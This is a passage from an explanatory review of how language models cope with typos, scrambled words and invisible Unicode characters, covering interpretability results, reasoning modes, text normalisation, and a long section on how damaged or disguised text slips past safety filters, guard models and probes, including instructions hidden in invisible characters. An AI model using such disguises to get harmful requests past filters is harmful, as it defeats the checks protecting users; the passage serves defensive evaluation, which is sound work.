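where training sets W, b and D so that x̂ stays close to x while the total of the strengths in z stays small.

Suresh and colleagues applied this method to a small GPT-2 model with 25 million parameters. They had trained it only on simple, correctly spelled stories, with each character as its own token. When every word contained a typo, the number of active features in one of its later layers rose by nearly 30%. The typos didn't change the length of the text, and because each character was a token, they didn't change how the text was split into tokens either. The extra features must therefore come from the wrong letters.

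The researchers call the additional features spurious and regard them as potential distractions. That is reasonable for the small model, which had never seen a typo and so couldn't have learned to repair one. Llama-3.1-8B also showed more active features on mistyped exam questions, but it has seen many typos in training. Some of its extra features could be useful because they represent "this word is misspelled" or the several words that a misspelling might stand for. Counting features can't show whether the extra ones reflect confusion or repair, but switching them off while the model answers mistyped questions might.

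### Patching one head at a time

Activation patching tests what a part of a model contributes. Researchers run the model on clean and damaged text, then repeat the damaged run with one attention head's output replaced by its output from the clean run. If the model's predictions move back towards the clean ones, that head carries information that the damage disturbed.

*How Perturbations Propagate* did this for all 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 model. Recovery tended to be greatest for heads that make the model more likely to repeat the token they attend to. With random replacement tokens, the rank correlation between this copying tendency and recovery was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.73 in a separate analysis that accounted for each head's layer and the size of its effect on the vectors.

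This result provides little evidence about typos. Patching requires both texts to have the same number of tokens in matching positions, so the researchers used it only for replaced or reordered tokens. Unlike a random replacement token, a misspelling usually preserves some of the original word. The researchers also describe their result as an association and don't claim that copying causes the recovery. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and larger models may work differently.

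### Whether rotary position encoding explains scrambling

Zhuo and colleagues attribute the tolerance of scrambled words to rotary position encoding, a common way of telling a model where each token stands. It rotates pairs of numbers in a token's query and key, the two vectors that determine attention, by angles proportional to the token's position. When a token at position m attends to one at position n, only the distance between them affects the result:

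score = qᵀ R(n − m) k

Here q is the query of the attending token, k is the key of the token it attends to, and R rotates each pair of numbers by its own angle per position. The letters of a scrambled word stay close together, so the distances between them hardly change. Zhuo and colleagues think this lets the model treat the letters as a group and reassemble the word without first restoring their order.

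The encoding may help, but it doesn't hide the order. Some pairs rotate so slowly that a move of two or three places barely changes them, but others rotate by as much as a radian, or about 57 degrees, per position. A model can use the faster pairs to distinguish "form" from "from".

Rotary position encoding also can't explain why some models tolerate scrambling and others don't. All Qwen3 models use it, yet when every eligible word was scrambled, the largest solved 71.6% of the problems and the smallest solved 0.8%. At most, the encoding makes it easier for models to learn to read scrambled text. To test that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different position encodings and compare them on scrambled text.

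Zhuo and colleagues also argue that the model doesn't follow a fixed internal rule such as "skip every selector". They found that its vectors for noisy and clean text became less similar as the text grew longer, whereas a stable rule should work equally well at any length. But a model that followed a rule imperfectly could also accumulate mistakes over a longer text. Their finding that Qwen3-30B copes far better with one repeated selector than with a random mixture is better evidence, because a rule that covered all selectors would handle both equally well.

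### What thinking mode adds

Thinking mode gives a model more room to work out damaged words, whether or not it writes a full copy. It helped Qwen3 considerably with the heavy typos of Typo-Method:

| Model | 30% of eligible words | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, non-thinking | 48.2% | 29.5% | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 61.6% | 37.6% | 18.5% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking | 50.3% | 38.7% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
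| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 68.4% | 51.0% | 29.9% | 6.6% |

The two modes differ by less than two points on clean problems, so most of the gain must come from better handling of the damage. DeepSeek-V3.1 gained even more from thinking when the input contained invisible characters. With three selectors per visible character, the non-thinking version, DeepSeek-Chat, scored 32.8%, while the thinking version, DeepSeek-Reasoner, scored 70.6%.

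Reasoning hurts in other cases. It lowered Qwen3-235B's score when every eligible word was scrambled, and keyboard errors seemed to lower GPT-5.4's accuracy more with reasoning than without it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* compared GPT-4o's direct answers with its step-by-step ones. Under keyboard errors, answering step by step raised its score from 76% to 85% on PIQA but lowered it from 80% to 74% on HellaSwag. It also lowered the HellaSwag score by five points on clean text, so typos explain little of that loss.

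These results suggest that thinking helps most when the text is hard to decode but still recoverable. With light damage, a strong model can usually read the words without it, so thinking adds less. When too much is missing or uncertain, thinking may only produce more guesses.

Thinking mode's accuracy gain doesn't seem to come from more frequent rewriting. With one selector per character, Qwen3-30B was 57.5% accurate in thinking mode and 43.4% in non-thinking mode, but it wrote a copy in a similar share of its responses (65% and 67%). If the sorting covered only the final response, though, it would have missed any copies in the reasoning.

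Thinking improved the copies when the model was told to remove the noise. With two selectors per character, fewer responses included a copy (61%, down from 97%), but more included a correct one (31%, up from 11%).

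## Safety filters that read worse than the model they protect

Many chatbots and online platforms use a safety filter, a classifier or model that checks text for harmful content before or after another model handles it. When a message is damaged, the filter may fail to recognise a harmful request that the chatbot can still read. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) cites earlier studies in which disguised text got past well-known filters in up to 100% of cases.

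### When a mismatch is dangerous

The argument that damaged text makes a chatbot unsafe has three premises:

1. The damage lowers the filter's accuracy more than the chatbot's.
2. The chatbot acts on what it has understood.
3. Nothing else stops the request.

Damaging the text of a harmful request doesn't always get it past the filter and answered by the chatbot. A filter built on a strong language model may cope with damaged text as well as the chatbot does. A chatbot that understands the request can refuse it, as developers train chatbots to do. The damage can also reveal the attempt. Hardly anyone puts an invisible character after every letter by accident, so a program can flag such text without working out what it means.

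An invented example shows how the filter and the chatbot interact. Exposure is the share of harmful requests that get past the filter in a form the chatbot understands:

exposure = share the filter misses × share the chatbot understands

| Invented case | Filter misses | Chatbot understands | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean text, either chatbot | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Damaged text, weak chatbot | 60% | 10% | 6% |
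| Damaged text, strong chatbot | 60% | 80% | 48% |

When tested alone on damaged text, the filter has a miss rate of 60%, whichever chatbot it protects. This hardly matters with the weak chatbot, which can't read most of what gets through. Switching to the strong chatbot raises exposure eightfold, even though the filter is the same. Developers therefore need to test the filter and chatbot together, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

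The filter and the chatbot should also receive the same requests in that test, because multiplying their rates is accurate only if the filter's misses are unrelated to what the chatbot understands. In the last row, the true exposure could be anywhere from 40%, if the filter misses every request the chatbot can't read, to 60%, if the chatbot understands every request the filter misses. Refusals lower the harm further. If the strong chatbot refused nine in ten of the harmful requests it understood, it would answer 4.8% of all harmful requests instead of 48%.

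### Strong models as filters

SinoGlyphBench, the September 2026 test of disguised Chinese abuse, measured how reliably strong models filter harmful posts. Wang and colleagues asked twelve general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to label original and disguised posts as hostile, abusive, benign or too unclear to judge. When posts were disguised, the share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other posts that they wrongly called harmful rose by 4.7 points.

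The models also had to write out the visible text and the message behind it, so the researchers could see where each answer first went wrong. Depending on how closely these copies had to match the correct versions, the models misread the visible text in 17 to 34% of answers. In another 10 to 15%, they got the visible text right but not the message, and in 27 to 39% they recovered the message but chose the wrong label. The disguise probably caused few of these labelling errors, since the models also mislabelled about a third of the original posts.

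Warning the models about disguised characters barely helped. On a smaller, balanced set of text posts, the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the characters were disguised rose from 83.6% to 84.6% for one type of disguise and from 76.2% to 77.6% for the other.

SinoGlyphBench doesn't directly measure the gap in reading ability between a filter and the model it protects, because no second model acts on the posts. If the same model were both filter and chatbot, it would probably misread many of the same messages in both roles, and a request that neither can read does little harm. Using a strong model as the filter therefore narrows the gap, but harmful requests that it reads correctly and mislabels as harmless would still get through.

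### Twitch's AutoMod

On the streaming site Twitch, a tool called AutoMod checks chat messages before other viewers see them. The readers it protects are people rather than a chatbot. If they can read nearly all lightly altered messages, the share of harmful ones they see and understand is about equal to the share AutoMod misses.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, set up private channels and sent over 107,000 comments from four datasets through AutoMod. At the strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. It relied heavily on slurs to detect them. When the researchers added slurs to 110 hateful messages that it had missed, it caught all of them.

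The researchers also had GPT-4o alter 50 sensitive phrases with small changes meant to preserve the meaning. AutoMod caught all 50 originals but as few as 4% of the altered versions, depending on the type of change. The researchers chose the phrases by hand and 4% is the worst result, so these figures don't estimate how often AutoMod fails on altered messages in general. AutoMod caught nearly every altered version of some common slurs. It missed 78% of the hateful comments in the main test, so its weakness with altered spelling is only part of a larger problem.

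### A Polish test of guard models

A guard model is a language model or classifier trained specifically to recognise unsafe text. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) compared guard models and general-purpose models on 900 Polish texts, 700 of them unsafe. They then made 1 to 20 random changes to each text, such as typos, OCR errors and missing accents.

They scored the filters by macro F1. For one class, such as "unsafe", F1 combines precision P, the share of texts with that label that deserve it, and recall R, the share of texts deserving the label that get it:

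F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "safe" and "unsafe". A filter that labeled every text unsafe would score 0.438 on this test.

| Filter | Clean | Damaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HerBERT, trained on similar texts | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.810 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |

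GPT-4.1's macro F1 fell far more than its smaller version's. It dropped to between 0.51 and 0.56 with all three prompts that the researchers tried, so the result doesn't depend on one prompt. Macro F1 doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 missed more unsafe texts or flagged more safe ones. Either way, a developer can't assume that the more capable of two models will be the more robust filter.

HerBERT, a small Polish classifier, lost almost nothing on the damaged texts, but the test favored it because its training texts came from the same collection as the test texts. On a different set, translated into Polish from English, this version of HerBERT scored 0.678 and Llama Guard 0.784. When the researchers added training data from other sources, HerBERT improved slightly on the clean Polish texts, to 0.935, but dropped to 0.879 on the damaged ones.

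Most of the 900 texts are language models' answers, which rarely contain typos. The results would therefore be more informative about mismatches if most of the damaged texts were users' messages.

### A detector inside the chatbot

A filter can also be a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise malicious requests from the chatbot's internal vectors. A probe uses the results of the chatbot's own processing, so one might expect it to work whenever the chatbot understands the text.

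David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious messages, using data from 29 public datasets. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious ones. When messages contained an average of 3.3 small typing errors, it caught 85.4%, and changing the threshold didn't restore the original performance.

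The chatbots had much less trouble with the typos. David and colleagues gave Llama and two other models 100 prompts, each written without typos, with a few, and with one in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the answers and judged that the models had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs. The probe and the chatbot use the same internal vectors, so this is unusually direct evidence that a filter can fail on text that the model understands.

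The evidence that these failures lead to harmful answers is weaker. Typos changed whether the model refused in 27 of 294 pairs with harmful prompts. In 15 of these, the model answered a request that it had refused in clean form, and in 12 it refused one that it had answered. The net loss of three refusals was a much smaller change than the one in the probe's miss rate.

The probe is fragile because it uses only the vector at the end of the message. A typo changes the direction of the vector at its own token by about 50 degrees on average, but most of the effect fades within ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and trained the probe to read the vector at the end of that text. The chatbot then discarded the addition and answered the original message. The repaired probe caught 99.3% of malicious messages without typos and 98.7%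 of those with typos. Training the original probe on messages with typos helped less, raising detection on mistyped messages to 93.8%.

A probe can also combine vectors from the whole message. One that averaged them lost 0.3 points when the message had a few typing errors and 16.8 points when every second word had a typo. Another, which learned which tokens to give more weight, lost 0.5 points with a few errors and 3.8 points with a typo in every second word.

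Unfamiliar content was a bigger problem than typos. When David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training, the original probe caught only 38.9% of the malicious messages in them, even without typos, at the same rate of false alarms. The added text raised this to 47.2%.

### A hardened guard model

Some developers try to make the filter's tokenizer more robust. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small models that look for attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. The model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, describes a tokenizer modified to resist inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), the paper on the larger security system that includes these models, gives the same reason for the change.

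Fragmented tokens can hurt a small classifier even when every letter is correct, so the idea is reasonable, but the published scores don't measure how much it helps. On Meta's private English test, the larger guard model catches 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 21.2% for the previous version. Meta attributes the gain to a new training objective and doesn't report results for damaged text separately. An independent test could run the same guard model with its old and new tokenizers on clean and damaged versions of the same attacks. It would also need harmless messages with odd spacing, to check that the new tokenizer doesn't cause false alarms.

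### Flagging the damage itself

A filter that can't read a text may still detect that something is wrong with it. The usual method is to measure perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds the text. For a text of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after seeing the ones before it,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary English scores low because many words are easy to predict, and a string of random characters scores high. The filter blocks a message if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. It can also check the text in short stretches, so that a long clean passage doesn't hide a strange one.

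Zychlinski and Kainan, of the software company JFrog, used three small language models to measure the perplexity of about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. The scores of the ordinary and encoded prompts overlapped too much for perplexity alone to separate them. This may be partly because some encodings repeat a few symbols, which makes the next symbol easy to guess, while an ordinary prompt about an unusual subject can be hard to predict.

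One proposed filter uses a simpler measure, the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers have long tokens for common words but must cut encoded text into short pieces. The best threshold was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, and it separated ordinary prompts from encoded ones with over 99% accuracy. The check adds almost no computation, because the service has to tokenize the message anyway.

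That accuracy applies to fully encoded English, not to typos. "He has two dogs." has 16 characters and typically five tokens, or 3.2 characters per token. If someone types "dpgs" instead of "dogs" and the tokenizer splits it into two tokens, the average falls to 2.67, below all the thresholds. One typo would matter less in a longer message, but the method still needs testing on ordinary messy messages before anyone uses it to block them.

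If only part of a message is encoded, the average over the whole text may look normal, so Zychlinski and Kainan also apply the threshold to short runs of tokens. Each message then gets many checks, and a single rare name or mistyped word could trigger one of them.

### Voting over damaged copies

Some defences add noise to the prompt. SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt and changes random characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, a program checks whether each answer complies with a harmful request, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

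The method was aimed at attacks that add an optimised string of nonsense to a request. Such strings tend to stop working after a few random changes, as Cherepanova and Zou also found, so the model refuses most of the altered copies. But a misspelled, readable request doesn't depend on one exact sequence of characters, and more random changes won't repair its spelling.

Voting can make the result worse. Suppose a filter judges five copies of a message independently and goes with the majority. If it judges each copy correctly 80% of the time, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If damage to the text has lowered its accuracy to 40% per copy, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Real copies share the damage in the original message, so their errors aren't independent and voting helps less than this calculation suggests.

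A service that adds errors to messages may make the chatbot's answers worse for ordinary users whose messages already contain typos, because typos do more damage together than they would separately. It also has to run the chatbot several times for each message.

### False alarms

A filter that flags anything odd-looking can avoid most misses, but it will also flag many harmless messages. David and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that over 40% of users' messages to language models contain typos or grammatical errors. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, notes that informal spelling is common on social networks, where some people also misspell words on purpose to avoid moderation. A misspelling alone is therefore weak evidence of what its writer intended.

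Results from SinoGlyphBench suggest that unusual characters can make models more likely to flag a post as harmful, regardless of its content. False alarms rose by 5.1 percentage points when the disguise covered the words that determined the label, and by 4.8 points when it covered only the other words. On a platform, a 4.8-point rise would mean about 48,000 extra false alarms per million harmless posts written that way. Wang and colleagues warn against treating visual irregularity as a sign of harm, since dialect, mixed scripts and creative typography can look irregular too.

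Dialects cause false alarms even when the words are spelled correctly by the dialect's own conventions. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, describe earlier research in which hate speech classifiers associated features of African-American English with hate. For their own audit, they sent five million queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The services too often flagged replies that argued against hate speech and slurs that members of the targeted group had reclaimed.

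AutoMod had the same weakness. Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o use 20 sensitive phrases in harmless sentences, such as educational or empowering ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses. It also missed hateful sentences that didn't contain a sensitive phrase.

There is less evidence for languages other than English. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025) compared moderation tools on Darija, the Arabic dialect of Morocco. Claude scored an F1 of 0.743 on toxic texts but only 0.492 on harmless ones, because it flagged too many of them as toxic. The company that made the benchmark also makes the top-ranked tool, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

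Filters that measure text without interpreting it can fail on whole writing systems. Chinese and Arabic tend to have fewer characters per token than English, so a filter with a threshold set for English can flag ordinary text in these languages as encoded. Zychlinski and Kainan address this by using GPT-2's tokenizer, which usually splits a single Chinese or Arabic character into several tokens, to identify the script so that the filter doesn't apply the English threshold. They didn't test disguised text in those scripts.

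The harm a false alarm does depends on how the service responds. If it blocks every message with unusual tokens, it will shut out some people who write in dialect, type badly or use a script that the tokenizer handles poorly. It could instead send those messages to a slower, more accurate filter, or clean the text and check it again. Even a check with many false alarms could then be useful, because harmless messages would usually be delayed a little rather than blocked.

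## Cleaning the text before the model reads it

Normalisation repairs damaged text before a filter or chatbot receives it. Some programs replace characters by fixed rules, and others have a second language model rewrite the message. Fixed rules need little computation and give predictable results, but they repair only certain kinds of damage. A language model can repair more, but it can also introduce mistakes.

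### One sentence, step by step

The sentence in this table should read "The café baker took 12 boxes from the kitchen." A dot stands for a zero-width space and a small circle for a variation selector. The é consists of an e and a separate accent, and the o in "bоxes" is Cyrillic.

| Step | Sentence afterwards | What the step repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The café 𝐛𝐚𝐤𝐞𝐫 to·ok 1◦2 bоxes form the kitchin. | |
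| NFC | The café 𝐛𝐚𝐤𝐞𝐫 to·ok 1◦2 bоxes form the kitchin. | é is now one code point |
| NFKC | The café baker to·ok 1◦2 bоxes form the kitchin. | the bold letters |
| Deleting format characters | The café baker took 1◦2 bоxes form the kitchin. | the zero-width space |
| Deleting variation selectors | The café baker took 12 bоxes form the kitchin. | the selector |
| Mapping look-alikes | The café baker took 12 boxes form the kitchin. | the Cyrillic о |
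| Correcting spelling | The café baker took 12 boxes form the kitchen. | "kitchin" |
| Rewriting by a model | The café baker took 12 boxes from the kitchen. | "form" |

NFC and NFKC are two of the four normalisation forms that the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines. They all begin by taking characters apart. A canonical decomposition splits é into an e and an accent, and puts several accents on one letter into a fixed order. A compatibility decomposition also replaces variants of a character with the plain version, so 𝐛 becomes b and the joined letters ﬁ become f and i. The program can then stop or put letters and accents back together:

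| | Stop after taking apart | Put back together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical | NFD | NFC |
| Compatibility | NFKD | NFKC |

None of the forms merges characters because they look alike. Even NFKC leaves the Cyrillic о unchanged, because it is a separate letter rather than a variant of the Latin o. The forms also leave zero-width spaces and variation selectors in place, and they never change plain English letters, so "kitchin" and "form" remain.

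### Invisible characters and look-alikes

Unicode classifies zero-width spaces, joiners and text-direction marks as format characters (Cf), but variation selectors as nonspacing marks (Mn), the same category as accents stored as separate code points. A program that deletes every Cf character therefore leaves all 256 variation selectors in the text, and would do nothing against the UCC-Inj noise that Zhuo and colleagues used. Deleting every Mn character would remove the selectors, but also those accents. It is safer to delete the selectors by their two ranges, U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF.

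The order of the steps matters too. If a selector is between an e and its accent, NFC can't join them, so the program has to run NFC again after deleting the selector.

A program needs a table to detect look-alike characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) sets out ways to detect suspicious text, and its accompanying data file maps about 6,565 characters to others that resemble them, according to the blogger paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. A program uses the file to reduce two strings to "skeletons", and if the skeletons match, the strings look alike. This can show that someone has registered "аdmin" with a Cyrillic а to pass as "admin".

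A skeleton is a poor replacement for the original text. The file turns a capital I into a lowercase l, so "Italy" becomes "ltaly". Documentation on MetaCPAN, a library of Perl software, warns that the result should not be displayed, stored or transmitted. The file and NFKC also convert 31 characters differently. The old long s, as in "congreſs", becomes an s under NFKC and an f in the file, so the spelling depends on which step comes first.

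To clean text, a developer needs a smaller table of look-alike letters and a rule for when to use it. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") consists of three letters that look Latin, and a table applied everywhere would turn it into "cop". The program can instead map only words that mix alphabets, like "bоxes" with a Cyrillic "о". This rule misses an English word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, unless the program also considers the surrounding words.

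### What cleaning breaks

The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because both can change its meaning. They turn 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. They also turn ¼ into a 1, a slash and a 4, so 1¼ cups of flour in a recipe becomes 11/4 cups. If a proof uses ℝ for the real numbers and R for something else, both end up as R. The damage is hard to notice because the new text contains only normal characters.

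Removing accents does little harm in English but a great deal in other languages. In Vietnamese, "ma", "má", "mà", "mả", "mã" and "mạ" are different words, and without accents they are all "ma". Thai tone marks and several Thai vowels belong to the Unicode category Mn (nonspacing marks), so a program that deletes the whole category removes parts of words.

Some invisible characters are part of a word's spelling. The Persian for "a letter" (*nāme-i*) and "names of" (*nāmhā-ye*) can have the same visible letters in the same order, with a zero-width non-joiner in the first to distinguish them. In Sinhala, the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner, and the letters take a different shape without it.

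Emoji also depend on joiners. The black bird emoji consists of a bird, a zero-width joiner and a black square, so deleting the joiner leaves a bird of the usual colour next to a square. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) tested three programs that linguists use to count words in large collections of text, and none recognised every emoji. Two recognised 30 of the 31 emoji from one Unicode version, missing only the black bird. NFKC would also have altered 31 emoji in the test list, such as ™, which it turns into the letters "TM". Di Cristofaro therefore replaced each emoji with its official name before applying NFKC. Some emoji also need variation selectors. The emoji of a 1 on a key contains one directly after the digit, so even a rule that deletes selectors only after digits needs an exception.

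Computer code in plain English characters passes through all four Unicode normalization forms unchanged, but other common cleaning steps can break it. Python uses the spaces at the start of a line to group commands, so reducing every run of spaces to one destroys that structure. A spelling corrector may change a variable name in one place but not in another, or change the name Jon to John.

Cleaning can remove what the user is asking about. A teacher may want a chatbot to find the mistakes in a pupil's essay, but a spelling corrector would fix them before the chatbot read it. The Unicode Consortium's *Security Issues FAQ* describes fake web addresses that differ from real ones by a similar-looking character. If someone asks whether such an address is genuine, and a program has already replaced the look-alike with the character it imitates, the chatbot receives the real address and will probably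 say yes.

### Where to put the cleaning

A developer can clean text in the application, in the tokenizer or in the safety filter. The application offers the most flexibility, because the developer knows what each text is for. A shop can apply NFKC normalization and spelling correction to queries in its search box, but leave the input to its coding assistant unchanged.

Cleaning in the tokenizer treats all text the same way, in training and in use, and nobody can switch it off for a single message. XGLM's tokenizer, for example, converts stylised letters to plain ones, but most of the fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared do less cleaning. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that look-alike letters raised the number of tokens to between 3.4 and 4.1 times the original in three older models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, so these models' tokenizers evidently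 don't turn the letters back into Latin ones.

Cleaning only the filter's copy of a message is risky, because the filter and the chatbot then receive different texts. If a message contains a harmless question and an instruction in invisible characters, the filter deletes those characters and approves the question, but the chatbot still receives the hidden instruction. Cleaning only the chatbot's copy is no better, because the filter then has to check a disguised request that the chatbot receives in plain text.

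The program should clean the message once and give the same result to both the filter and the chatbot. It should also keep the original, so that a person reviewing a blocked message can see what the sender typed and a teacher's question about spelling can go to the chatbot uncorrected. The filter can also use the number of deleted characters as a possible sign of deliberate disguise. Di Cristofaro does something similar for linguists by storing the original spelling of a changed word in a label beside the new one.

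### Cleaning training data

*DeBERTa-ConPara*, from October 2026, tests whether a detector of AI-written text works better when the text is cleaned first. Mady and colleagues trained the detector on about 1.5 million English texts, half of them written by people. Many came from RAID, a benchmark that includes altered versions of its texts, with changes such as look-alike letters, zero-width spaces, misspellings and paraphrasing.

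Their cleaning program maps look-alikes, replaces curly quotation marks and similar symbols with plain ones, applies NFKD and removes accents, deletes format characters and reduces runs of spaces. They trained one detector on raw texts and another on cleaned ones, then tested each on raw and cleaned versions of RAID's 672,000 hidden test texts. The table shows the share of AI-written texts that each caught with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human ones:

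| Training texts | Test texts | All | Unaltered texts only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaned | Raw | 79.48% | 95.28% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 94.52% | 95.44% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% | 97.17% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.57% | 96.98% |

Cleaning the test texts improved the detector trained on cleaned texts by 15.04 points and the one trained on raw texts by 2.79. Each comparison tests the same trained detector on raw and cleaned texts, so differences between training runs can't explain the gains.

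The gain came almost entirely from look-alikes and zero-width spaces. Mady and colleagues emphasise that detection rose from 11.05% to 96.98% for texts with look-alikes and from 1.12% to 96.98% for those with zero-width spaces. These figures appear to compare the table's first and last rows, so they combine the effects of cleaning the test texts and changing the training. Without cleaning, the detector trained on raw texts already caught 85.78% of texts with look-alikes and 73.80% of those with zero-width spaces, so cleaning added about 11 and 23 points to the best version. Results fell by 0.09 to 0.24 points for nine of the twelve categories of text.

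Cleaning the training texts was a mistake because it removed the examples of damage. Deleting the zero-width spaces from an altered text makes it identical to the original, so the usual search for duplicates removes it. Cleaning and removing duplicates reduced a sample of 1,892 RAID texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%. The detector therefore had no training examples of the look-alikes and zero-width spaces that appeared in the test.

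The benefit of training on raw texts is less certain when the test texts are clean. The detector trained on raw texts led by 2.05 points in that case, but each version was trained only once for this comparison, and three runs of one version differed by up to 10.68 points. When the test texts were not cleaned, it led by 14.30 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Training on raw texts also protects the detector if someone later finds a character that the cleaning program misses.

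Mady and colleagues repeated the test with Fast-DetectGPT, which judges a text by how probable its words are according to a language model and needs no training on labelled examples. Cleaning raised the chance that it ranked an AI-written text above a human one (0.5 means guessing) from 0.604 to 0.875 for zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 for look-alikes. It hardly changed the other results. Removing these characters therefore helps more than one kind of detector. But both kinds judge how a text is written, so the results don't measure how much cleaning would improve a chatbot's answers.

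### Language models as spelling correctors

No table of misspellings is as complete as the one for look-alikes. Informal writing is even harder to correct because many of its unusual spellings are deliberate. *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to convert social media posts to standard spelling word by word. It adds Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese to an older benchmark, bringing it to 17 sets of posts, some of which mix two languages.

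Their main measure is the error reduction rate, which compares the share of correct words before and after the program runs:

error reduction rate = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

If 10 of 100 words need changing and a program fixes 7 but spoils 2 correct ones, accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and the error reduction rate is 50%. A negative rate means the program spoiled more words than it fixed.

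The simplest method uses a list to replace each word with whatever human annotators most often wrote for it in the training posts, and leaves unknown words alone. Buaphet and colleagues also tested four language models, of which GPT-4o did best. In their full system, a small classifier marks the words that seem to need changing. The list handles those with a clear replacement, and the language model handles the rest, using the surrounding text and eight worked examples. ÚFAL, an older system, uses the byte-level model ByT5, fine-tuned for the task.

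| Posts | List alone | GPT-4o without the list | GPT-4o with the list | ÚFAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 64.9% | 58.6% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Vietnamese | 75.6% | 72.2% | 80.0% | 77.4% |
| Thai | 41.9% | 37.9% | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| Korean | 6.4% | −12.2% | −8.7% | −2.4% |
| Japanese | 5.8% | 20.5% | 22.5% | 39.2% |
| Turkish | 15.4% | 54.7% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| Average of all 17 | 38.3% | 49.1% | 53.5% | 53.6% |

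Without the list's help, GPT-4o did worse than the list on six of the 17 sets, including English. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 did worse than the list on average. On Korean, the list beat all four models even when they could use it. It did better by both of the paper's measures, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the Korean accuracy figures imply much larger losses for the models than the error reduction rates do.

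The list does well because it changes little. On average, 88% of its changes were right, compared with 84% for GPT-4o's full system, but it made only 43% of the necessary changes, while GPT-4o's system made 63%. It suits slang and abbreviations, which many people spell the same way, better than random typos such as "kitchin", which may never have occurred in the training posts. It also benefited from training posts that came from the same sources as the test posts.

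The models' most common error was choosing the wrong replacement, followed by changing words that the annotators had left alone. The classifier limits this second kind of error and saves money. It cut the tokens processed by the language model by 95%, from 77.8 million to 3.7 million. However, the language model cannot correct a word that the classifier misses, and in Korean the classifier's F1 score was only 0.59.

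All four language models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may correct spelling better. The benchmark also measures agreement with the annotators' spelling, which a chatbot does not always need. A model loses points for leaving "u" instead of writing "you", although any chatbot would understand the message.

### How much to clean

Cleaning is most worthwhile when the damage significantly hurts the model's performance and the repair is certain, as with variation selectors between letters in English text. NFC normalization is also a safe default, since it only unifies characters that are meant to look and behave the same.

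Spelling correction is harder to justify for a strong chatbot. A model such as Claude Opus 4.5 already copes well with typos, so a corrector has little to gain, and its own mistakes can outweigh the benefit. Take an imaginary corrector that fixes 80% of misspelled words and wrongly changes 1% of correct ones:

| Text of 1,000 words | Errors before | Old errors left | New errors | Errors after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
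| Very messy | 50 | 10 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Nearly clean | 5 | 1 | about 10 | about 11 |

The corrector more than halves the errors in the messy text but doubles them in the nearly clean text. The new errors are probably worse than the old ones. A chatbot can often work out that "bakre" means "baker", but if the corrector has changed it to "brake", the word no longer looks like a mistake.

A small classifier may still benefit from a corrector, because it is worse at working out a damaged word from context. For a chatbot, a developer could correct only words that aren't in any dictionary and leave names, numerals and code alone. This would miss "form" in the baker's sentence, but a capable chatbot can tell from the other words that it should be "from".

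## Models built or trained to tolerate damaged text

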